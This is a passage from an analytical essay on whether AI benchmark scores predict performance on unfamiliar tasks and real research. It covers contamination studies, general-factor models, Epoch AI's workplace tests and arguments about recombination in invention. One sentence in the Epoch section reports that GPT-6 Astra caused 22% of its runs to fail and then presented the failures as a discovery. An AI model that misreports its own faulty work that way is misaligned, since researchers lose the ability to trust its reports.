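|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 38 points |
| 90% | 61% | 29 points |
| 98% | 85% | 13 points |

The correlation in this example is perfect, so the familiar scores rank the models correctly, but scores on the two kinds of task are still far apart. A forecaster who knew the slope and intercept could correct for this gap, but estimating them requires first testing several models on the unfamiliar tasks.

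Scores can rise by very different amounts on the two kinds of task. Between the last two rows, the familiar score rises by 8 points and the unfamiliar one by 24. Someone who watched only the familiar benchmark might think progress was slowing as the score approached 100%. With a slope of 0.5 and the same intercept, the unfamiliar score would rise by 15 points, from 36% to 51%, still almost twice the familiar gain.

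A linear forecast would have greatly underestimated the recent growth in ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-6 improved only slightly over GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, so a line of slope 1 through GPT-5.6's scores would have predicted about 11% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but GPT-6 reached 62.7%.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On tissue slides from different hospitals, models with almost the same accuracy on familiar slides differed widely in accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later found real datasets where models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on unfamiliar data.

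Much broader training can also raise a model's score on unfamiliar tasks above what its score on familiar ones would predict. OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, matched a conventional model's 76.2% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, CLIP scored 72.3% and the conventional model 32.6%. CLIP's training data probably included more pictures of that kind, so the test may have been more familiar to it. The same problem affects any comparison of frontier models, because each company trains on different data.

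Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions in the style of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia. Models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores hardly fell, so the new passages were not inherently much harder.

Small language models also show a nearly linear relationship between performance on familiar and less familiar text. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of data and the training settings. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Loss on text about programming languages was a nearly linear function of loss on text like the training data. But the training data included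 a lot of code, so the two kinds of text differed only mildly, and the models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

The pattern largely disappeared when Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same models further on Python programs. A model's loss before this extra training did not reliably predict its loss afterward. Frontier models go through a great deal of training after pretraining, so this exception may matter more for them than the pattern itself.

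Models that score almost the same on familiar tasks can score very differently on unfamiliar ones. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) describes an older experiment in which 100 copies of the language model BERT were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar sentences. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

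Some copies had apparently learned to rely on overlapping words, which works on most familiar examples, while others had learned something closer to grammar. A familiar benchmark can't distinguish two methods that give the same answers on it. If the process claim is right and models mostly match patterns, this kind of hidden difference should be common.

### How far benchmarks agree

Benchmarks in the same subject usually rank models in similar ways. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 15 benchmarks ranked 11 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The benchmarks' average tau with others in their subject ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. If there are no ties, that means they agreed on 76% to 90% of pairs on average.

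Those percentages are less impressive than they look. The largest model had almost 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a benchmark could get many pairs right just by ranking large models above small ones.

The same study shows that models' scores can change a lot while their ranking barely changes. Qian and colleagues built shorter benchmarks from about a third of the questions, favouring those on which stronger models beat weaker ones. The best model's average rose from 69% to 92%, while the worst one's fell from 29% to 15%. The overall ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.93.

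*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast on eight agent benchmarks. The researchers ran only some of the tasks and predicted the full results. The predicted rankings stayed accurate across five ways of testing them, but the predicted scores became much less accurate in the harder of these tests.

Agreement is weaker across different kinds of agent work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on predictive validity, cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues in which rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, two benchmarks would rank about 61% of pairs of systems in the same order at the low end and 83% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance.

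Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agents are tuned to particular kinds of task and don't generalize robustly. The correlations are consistent with that, but noisy or faulty benchmarks would also lower them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a 2025 review in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for wrong work. Errors like these reduce a correlation to roughly

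true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true correlation is 0.85 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the observed correlation is only 0.68.

Patel and colleagues also discuss a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45. That interval rules out close agreement between the rankings, but it is too wide to show that the public ranking was useless.

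Competitions may exaggerate the problem. Teams can adjust their agents to the public tasks, and the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores among them, which left many ties to be broken. In their paper, Patel and colleagues propose but don't run more controlled tests, such as ranking agents on jobs involving chillers and checking whether the ranking holds for hydraulic pumps.

Safety benchmarks are an extreme case, because performance carries over between them much less than it does between tests of problem-solving. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found a Kendall's *W* of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to an average correlation between rankings of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3, or about −0.2, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models.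 The benchmarks covered different risks, and a model that resists one kind of attack might be no better protected against another.

### Why the best models are the hardest to rank

Most of these correlations come from groups that include weak models. Forecasters usually care about the few best ones, whose familiar scores are close together, and correlations shrink in such a narrow group. If the correlation across all models is *r*, and the best models' familiar scores are spread only *u* times as widely as everyone's, the correlation among the best models is about

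*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, this comes to 0.46. A benchmark that is excellent at separating frontier models from old ones can therefore be poor at ranking the frontier models themselves.

A model can lead on a combined benchmark score and still trail on a particular kind of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra at one point scored 166 on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which combines results from many tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Someone choosing a model to write programs would have done better to use the software engineering score than the combined index.

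### One ability or shared training

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on very different ones. Researchers call what these scores have in common a general factor, a single quantity that raises performance on almost everything.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested how much a general factor can predict. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions across 163 tasks. In each trial, they held out ten models and fitted a statistical model to the other 55. Given a held-out model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the statistical model predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6.

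In the simplest version of their method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The full version adds a few narrower abilities to the general one. If *α* is 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. At ability 2 the chances rise to 88% and 27%.

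This would explain why accuracy on two tests so often falls on a line. If the same ability determines scores on both tests, and the questions within each test are equally difficult, then a transform much like the probit makes the relationship between the scores linear. The difference in difficulty between the tests sets the intercept, and the ratio of their *α* values sets the slope. Models fall off the line when something other than the shared ability affects their scores on one of the tests.

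Krumdick and colleagues could estimate the difficulty of the 112 tasks because 55 other models had already attempted them, so the tasks were unseen only for the new model. For a task that no model has tried, *δ* is unknown. A forecaster may still be able to use a general factor to predict which model will do best, but not whether it will score 12% or 73%. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

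Estimates of narrower abilities carry over less well from one benchmark to another. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematical ability into 35 parts and estimated them for 41 models on three benchmarks. The median correlation between estimates of the same ability from two benchmarks was 0.66. They also predicted which questions each model would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.80 to 0.89 for questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from another. The small drop is encouraging, but two of the benchmarks overlap, since MMLU-Pro reuses some questions from MMLU.

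Memorization can produce a general factor even when models have equal ability. Suppose every model can work out 40% of the questions on any benchmark, and each has also memorized some of the answers. A model that has memorized nothing scores 40%. One that has memorized half scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. If the memorized share varies between models but is the same on every benchmark for a given model, scores on all the benchmarks will correlate perfectly, and a statistician will find a strong general factor. On newly written questions, every model would score 40%.

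Practice can have a similar effect without any memorized answers. Companies train models on many of the kinds of problems that benchmarks use, such as competition mathematics and repairs to open-source software. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave older and newer models the same practice before testing them. After adjusting for the computing power used in pretraining, they found that most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. The practice taught real skills, but only for tasks of that kind.

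Either ability or shared training data could explain the correlations among existing benchmarks equally well. The two explanations imply different results on a test whose questions were written after the models were trained.

### Rewritten and freshly written tests

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested whether models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, would hold up on new problems. They had people write about 1,200 problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, without help from AI. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the original questions, a sign of memorization, tended to drop more.

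GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published the same year, changed only the names and numbers in the original problems. GPT-4o lost less than one point, while several smaller models lost considerably more. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem about counting kiwis, the researchers added that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

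By 2025 researchers were rewriting harder problems, and strong models lost points too. Putnam-AXIOM (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the Putnam, a very hard competition for American and Canadian university students. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower when the researchers changed names and numbers. The other 18 models also did worse on the altered problems.

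Scores near 100% do not fully explain the small losses on GSM8K. A fall from 95% to 94% is a change of 0.09 on the probit scale, whereas o1-preview's drop on the Putnam problems is 0.56. More likely, the strong models could solve the school problems whether or not they had memorized them, but could solve some of the Putnam problems only from memory. Weak models may have relied on memory in the same way for some GSM8K problems. If so, the size of the drop depends less on a model's overall ability than on whether the test is near the limit of what the model can solve without memorization.

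How well the scores predict also depends on what researchers change in the problems. MATH-Perturb (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters competition problems so that the original method no longer works, but keeps the wording similar. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. The new problems may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. But the researchers also saw models apply the old method without checking whether it still worked, much as models in the riddle experiment looked for a trick that was no longer there.

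Contamination can affect models' rankings as well as their scores. The MathArena project (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on competitions as soon as they take place, and found strong signs that models had seen the problems of AIME 2024. In the study by Qian and colleagues, AIME 2024 also agreed least with other mathematics benchmarks. Contamination could be the reason, but so could having only 30 questions. A model that would get half of such questions right in the long run can easily score 9 percentage points above or below 50% on a test that short.

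*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models could often name the faulty file from a written description of a software bug, without seeing any of the code. Their accuracy was as high as 76% on projects in the popular benchmark SWE-bench, but no higher than 53% on other projects. Someone who has worked on a program for years could do the same, so this is partly useful knowledge, but it doesn't help with a program the model hasn't seen before.

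All these models are old by late-2026 standards. A more recent comparison uses the strategy game Slay the Spire, which came out nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the original's base difficulty, 17% at the original's hardest difficulty, and 35% at the sequel's hardest difficulty.

Astra scored higher on the sequel than on the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher score doesn't mean that Astra plays unfamiliar games better. One way to adjust for the difference in difficulty is to compare Astra with the best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting of the original and about 95% in the sequel. On the probit scale, Astra was practically the same distance behind them in both games (1.99 in the original and 2.03 in the sequel).

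If Astra had relied heavily on guides to the old game, it should have fallen further behind in the new one. The comparison is imperfect because people have also had far less time to learn the sequel, and because a sequel shares many ideas with the original, which makes it closer to a variant than to a new kind of game.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Real jobs involve a particular organisation's standards and unwritten habits, so they are less familiar to models than most benchmarks. Epoch AI tested models on its own work in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools, research on data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task.

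In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that staff graded AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable, for instance, produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

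*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round. The two newest models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

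With only 11 tasks, chance could account for part of the gap. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be a little over two standard errors, so there would probably be a real difference, but its true size could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30.

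Another broad test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks came from one small research organisation, so neither result settles which model is better at unfamiliar work in general. When two models score this closely on familiar benchmarks, their ranking on unfamiliar tasks can depend on which tasks are chosen.

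The two Epoch rounds also show how hard it is to predict improvements in scores. If the rounds are comparable, Fable gained about 17 points with its new version, while Astra gained none. A forecast of equal gains would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

Steady growth in the average share of requirements a model meets could produce a sudden change in how many tasks it completes. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It meets all 20 about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). At 95% per requirement, it meets all 20 about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Requirements in real work aren't independent, but the example helps explain how a model could average 82% and still fail every task.

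Epoch's choice of tasks also hides some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes the test more useful for finding what models still can't do, but the average score then leaves out some of the jobs models have learned to do.

### Familiar ideas in research tasks

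The research tasks in Epoch's test come closest to requiring something new. In the November round, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a pilot experiment a month earlier, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying.

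Reusing ideas is normal in research, and not all the tasks required a new method. Accepting the first result and mistaking a faulty setup for a finding may be more serious weaknesses, because a researcher who did either would often fail to notice whether a good new idea worked. This weakness doesn't show in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects mistakes, but research plans have no comparable check.

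Another Epoch test, InnovationEval, directly measures whether AI agents can invent a new technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to improve the training of an AI model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

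That is a poor result compared with the same generation of models' scores on familiar coding and mathematics tests, but the standard was high. Researchers publish the ideas that work, and usually discard many others for each one. A typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short of one of the year's successful inventions. Epoch's early results cover a single technique, so a fairer estimate would need to test more techniques and include human teams who start without knowing the answer.

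## The argument that variant-finding limits what models can do

A sceptic can accept everything models achieved in 2026 and still expect them to fall short of what forecasters care about most. The argument has three premises.

1. Most of the tasks that models do well are variants.
2. The process behind that success doesn't extend to problems that no known pattern fits.
3. The tasks that matter most to forecasts, such as automating research, require solving problems of that kind.

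If all three premises are true, rising benchmark scores overstate what future models will be able to do. The third premise is about research rather than AI, so it can be tested against the history of human invention.

### Chollet, Kambhampati and Marcus

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects to treating scores as evidence of intelligence at all. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. Skill itself "is merely the output of the process of intelligence". If one program masters a game after 20 rounds and another after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is far more intelligent. With unlimited experience, a system can become very skilled at many tasks and still generalize badly, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

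ARC-AGI-3 applies part of this definition by counting actions, and with the provider adapter the best models have caught up with people. But it counts only actions taken during the game, so it leaves out all the earlier training, which Chollet's definition would include. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the further problem that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

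Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, describes the process language models use as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word, rather than returning exactly what was stored as a database does, so the answer can differ from everything in its training data and still depend on it.

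Kambhampati's group tested this by taking puzzles about stacking blocks and replacing the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. The logic stayed the same, but GPT-4 did far worse. When the group later tried o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. It still depended partly on familiar wording, but a system that could only retrieve should have failed nearly all the disguised puzzles, as earlier models had.

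The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the boldest claim. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He described one of the original experiments in an interview with the same magazine. A small network learned to copy even numbers written in binary, where 6 is 110 and 7 is 111. It could copy some even numbers it had never seen, but not odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network had never had to produce a final 1.

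Marcus doesn't think AGI is impossible. *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (Axios, December 2025) reported his view that language models are useful but will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, whereas AGI could.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. According to *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both could be correct, since a company can fix an example by training on more material like it without fixing the underlying problem. But the theory isn't much use for forecasting if every failure counts as support for it and no fix counts against it.

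### Whether most successes are variants

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how finely one divides problems into kinds. Only about a third of the zero-days on Google's lists were variants of a particular earlier flaw, but nearly all recorded flaws belong to a known class. These figures mostly describe flaws that people found. If models' discoveries have a similar mix, that is more evidence about which flaws software contains than about what models can do.

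Mathematics has no comparable figure, because nobody has graded the October results for novelty. Any claim that most of them are variants, or that most are original, is a guess.

### What lies outside the training data

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard defends a version of premise 2 that allows for a lot of creativity. According to *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he thinks models are good at combining remembered material in interesting ways but can't move outside the training distribution. He adds that this distribution is so large that models can seem very creative without leaving it.

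A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to Howard by asking what would still count as "outside" if "inside" includes anything a model can form by recombining what people have written. A broad definition of "pattern" has the same flaw. To avoid it, critics need to say in advance which problems they expect models to fail to solve.

Some failures do fit premise 2. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. In one, the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has, given the number of Alice's brothers and sisters. (The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is a sister too.) Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their accuracy still varied greatly between versions. A model that fully understood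 the problem would do equally well on every version. But these are variants in the narrowest sense, so the failures show that models are unreliable on familiar problems, not that they are unable to solve unfamiliar ones.

An experiment on planetary orbits comes closer. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in Nature, describes how Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Instead of one law of gravity, the model produced a different wrong law for each system. This shows that a model can learn from data without finding the simple rule behind it. The result is weaker evidence about frontier models, which were also trained on physics textbooks and can write and test programs.

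However, models have learned to combine skills in ways they hadn't practised, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a code that an expert in the field had never seen. Mullainathan doubts that current models can infer general laws from sparse data, but still regards the disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture as a real conceptual advance. According to 张, he reasons that the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. The model also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

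These results don't refute the version of premise 2 held by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces new premises. He argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction and couldn't have deduced its premises, so he must have reached them by some third process.

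A proof in mathematics starts from accepted axioms, so Zahavy could classify all of the 2026 proofs as deduction. But the axioms don't specify which code to build or which lemma to try. A prover has to propose a construction before knowing whether it will work, much as a scientist proposes a hypothesis. The important difference is that a proof checker can quickly show whether the prover was right, whereas a physicist with little data may wait years to find out. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling models "structurally incapable", although they have yet to show that they can propose a new theory of nature and recognise that it is a good one.

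### How much of invention is recombination

Premise 3 assumes that research depends on ideas that fit no known pattern. Patents offer a way to check this, because the US patent office labels what is new in each one with technology codes from a set of about 161,000. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues analysed the patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two codes. The share with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

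Throughout the period, roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an existing one, but new codes became much rarer after about 1870. Youn and colleagues concluded that invention proceeds almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

The figures probably exaggerate this. When the patent office creates a code, it also adds the code to older patents that fit, so a nineteenth-century patent can carry a code defined in the twentieth. By the study's count, about 150,000 codes had accumulated by the late nineteenth century, more than 90% of the current total. Taken literally, that would mean people in 1900 already had nearly all the parts of modern technology, including those of the laser. More likely, many codes describe functions so broadly that old and new machines share them, which is another case of the resolution problem.

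Even a breakthrough can look ordinary in these data. The patent for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering practical, combined 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class, according to a preprint of the study by Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014).

Scientific papers show a similar mixture of old and new. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined which journals appeared together in the references of 17.9 million papers. They counted a pair of journals as unusual if it occurred less often than it would have if the citations were shuffled at random.

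Most papers relied on very common pairs. The researchers classed a paper as highly conventional if its typical pair was more common than the median paper's, and as novel if the most unusual tenth of its pairs included some rarer than chance would predict. They then counted how many papers of each kind became "hits", the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years.

| Share of papers that became hits | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
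|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that combined mostly conventional references with a few unusual combinations were the most likely to be among the most cited 5%, though they made up only 6.7% of the total. This suggests that influential science usually needs some novelty, but not much. However, citations measure influence rather than originality, and being in the top 5% is a low bar for a discovery. The method can also miss the kind of work that premise 3 is about. For example, Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it would have no score.

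### What cheap recombination would be worth

*Recombinant Growth*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1998), examines what follows if new ideas come from old ones. It compares research to cross-breeding plants to get better varieties. Each successful cross can become a parent of later ones, so the number of possible crosses soon becomes enormous. Growth is then limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable.

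In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, starts with a hundred ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, they add 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and these yield another 61 ideas. Growth is modest for several rounds, but the sixth round has about 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. That is enough to test every new pair through the sixth round, but from the seventh on, growth is limited by money for testing rather than by the supply of ideas.

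If research is like this, premise 3 is badly wrong. A machine that only recombined known ideas and tested the results using few resources would relieve the main constraint on progress without needing a new strategy.

But even when combinations are easy to test, testing more of them may bring diminishing returns. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), new combinations vary in how productive they are, and beating the current best gets steadily harder. Clancy's article illustrates this with productivity that follows a bell curve centred on zero. When the best known technology is at 0, beating it takes two tries on average. At 1, it takes about six, and at 5, more than three million.

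On the same curve, one combination in a million has a productivity above 4.75, and one in a billion is above 6.00. A machine fast enough to test a billion combinations instead of a million would therefore improve its best result by only about a quarter. It would do far better if it could tell which combinations were promising without testing them all, or if it found a new kind of part.

### Rare new parts

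A defender of premise 3 can reply that counting patents or papers gives too little weight to rare discoveries. With 161,000 codes, adding one more makes possible 161,000 new pairs and about 13 billion new sets of three. A tally would list the light bulb as one new part and desk lamps, headlights and spotlights as three recombinations, although none of the three could have happened without the bulb. The Yale economist Teng draws a similar distinction between novel innovation, which expands knowledge, and recombination, which puts it to use.

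The reply explains why a small share of new ideas could matter a great deal. But it supports premise 3 only if the rare new parts don't come from recombination themselves. The light bulb, for example, was a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb, and Edison found a filament by trying thousands of materials. In Weitzman's model, every new part starts as a combination of older ones. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether real science also includes parts that originate in some other way.

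### A machine that recombines everything

A hypothetical machine holds everything people knew at a certain date and can combine any of it perfectly with almost no effort, but it can't make new observations. How much of the science discovered after that date could it have reached?

In mathematics, recombination could in principle have reached nearly everything. A formal proof is a chain of permitted steps from accepted axioms, so every theorem that Lean has certified is, in a sense, a combination of old parts. This makes "recombination" too broad to be useful, because it hides the difficulty of choosing which combinations to pursue. As Clancy points out, 266 ideas can form about 10⁸⁰ different sets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that listed every combination would have produced the right theory along with vastly more wrong ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré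 thought that inventing was a matter of choosing, and that useless combinations never came to an inventor's mind.

Outside mathematics, it depends on what was missing at the time.

| Later result | Already known | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fast way to copy DNA (the polymerase chain reaction), 1983 | Enzymes that copy DNA, short DNA fragments, controlled heating | The combination |
| Special relativity, 1905 | Lorentz's equations, failed attempts to detect the ether | Giving up a single universal time |
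| General relativity, 1915 | Special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, the link between gravity and acceleration | Equations that connect matter to curvature |
| The universe's accelerating expansion, 1998 | General relativity, ways to measure distance from exploding stars | The measurements |

The machine should have found the DNA method years early. It could also have described an accelerating universe, but only as one of several possibilities, because nothing known beforehand showed which was true.

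Special relativity is the hardest case. Physicists had long believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but in 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Lorentz proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, which would hide the Earth's motion from the experiment.

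The machine could have considered dropping the ether, because dropping an assumption was already a familiar technique. Geometers had done it with Euclid's rule about parallel lines. But Lorentz's mature theory made the same predictions as Einstein's, so the machine could not have chosen between them by checking the data. It would have needed to prefer Einstein's account for its simplicity, since that account did not need the ether. According to 张, Mullainathan similarly thinks people should judge scientific AI by the simplicity and scope of its theories as well as its predictions.

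### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a real version of this experiment. In February 2026 he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He had earlier asked whether an AI system could invent the game of Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*.

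The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. Zahavy regards formulating Einstein's starting assumptions as the jump, and concedes that a modern model could plausibly deduce the theory from them. A model trained up to 1911 would have read some of those assumptions, so it might succeed mainly through recombination and deduction. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether it could make the jump.

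Several groups have begun to build models of this kind. According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900 and asked it about observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. Hla even gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein understand gravity. When prompted with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. It mostly failed by imitating the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were related.

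The failure of models trained on pre-1900 text to invent relativity is weak evidence about frontier models, because far less text survives from that period than current models train on. A model that can't do ordinary physics well has little chance of inventing relativity, even if it can make conceptual leaps.

A success could also mislead, because later knowledge can leak into the training data and the experimenters' questions can contain hints. The computer scientist Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to contain no information from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and digitised collections contain errors. A single modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer. Someone who tells a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity has also done part of Einstein's work already,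 since he had to decide that the conflict was worth years of effort.

The 1911 test also sets a far higher standard than premise 3 requires. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, yet they did useful research. A model could automate much of ordinary science without passing. Passing without leaks or heavy hints would be very strong evidence against premise 2.

### A weaker argument

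The original argument works only if "variant" has the same meaning in all three premises, and it is hard to find one that makes them all true.

| Meaning of "variant" | Premise 1: most successes are variants | Premise 2: success doesn't extend further | Premise 3: key research needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem with a close predecessor | Doubtful | False | Probably true |
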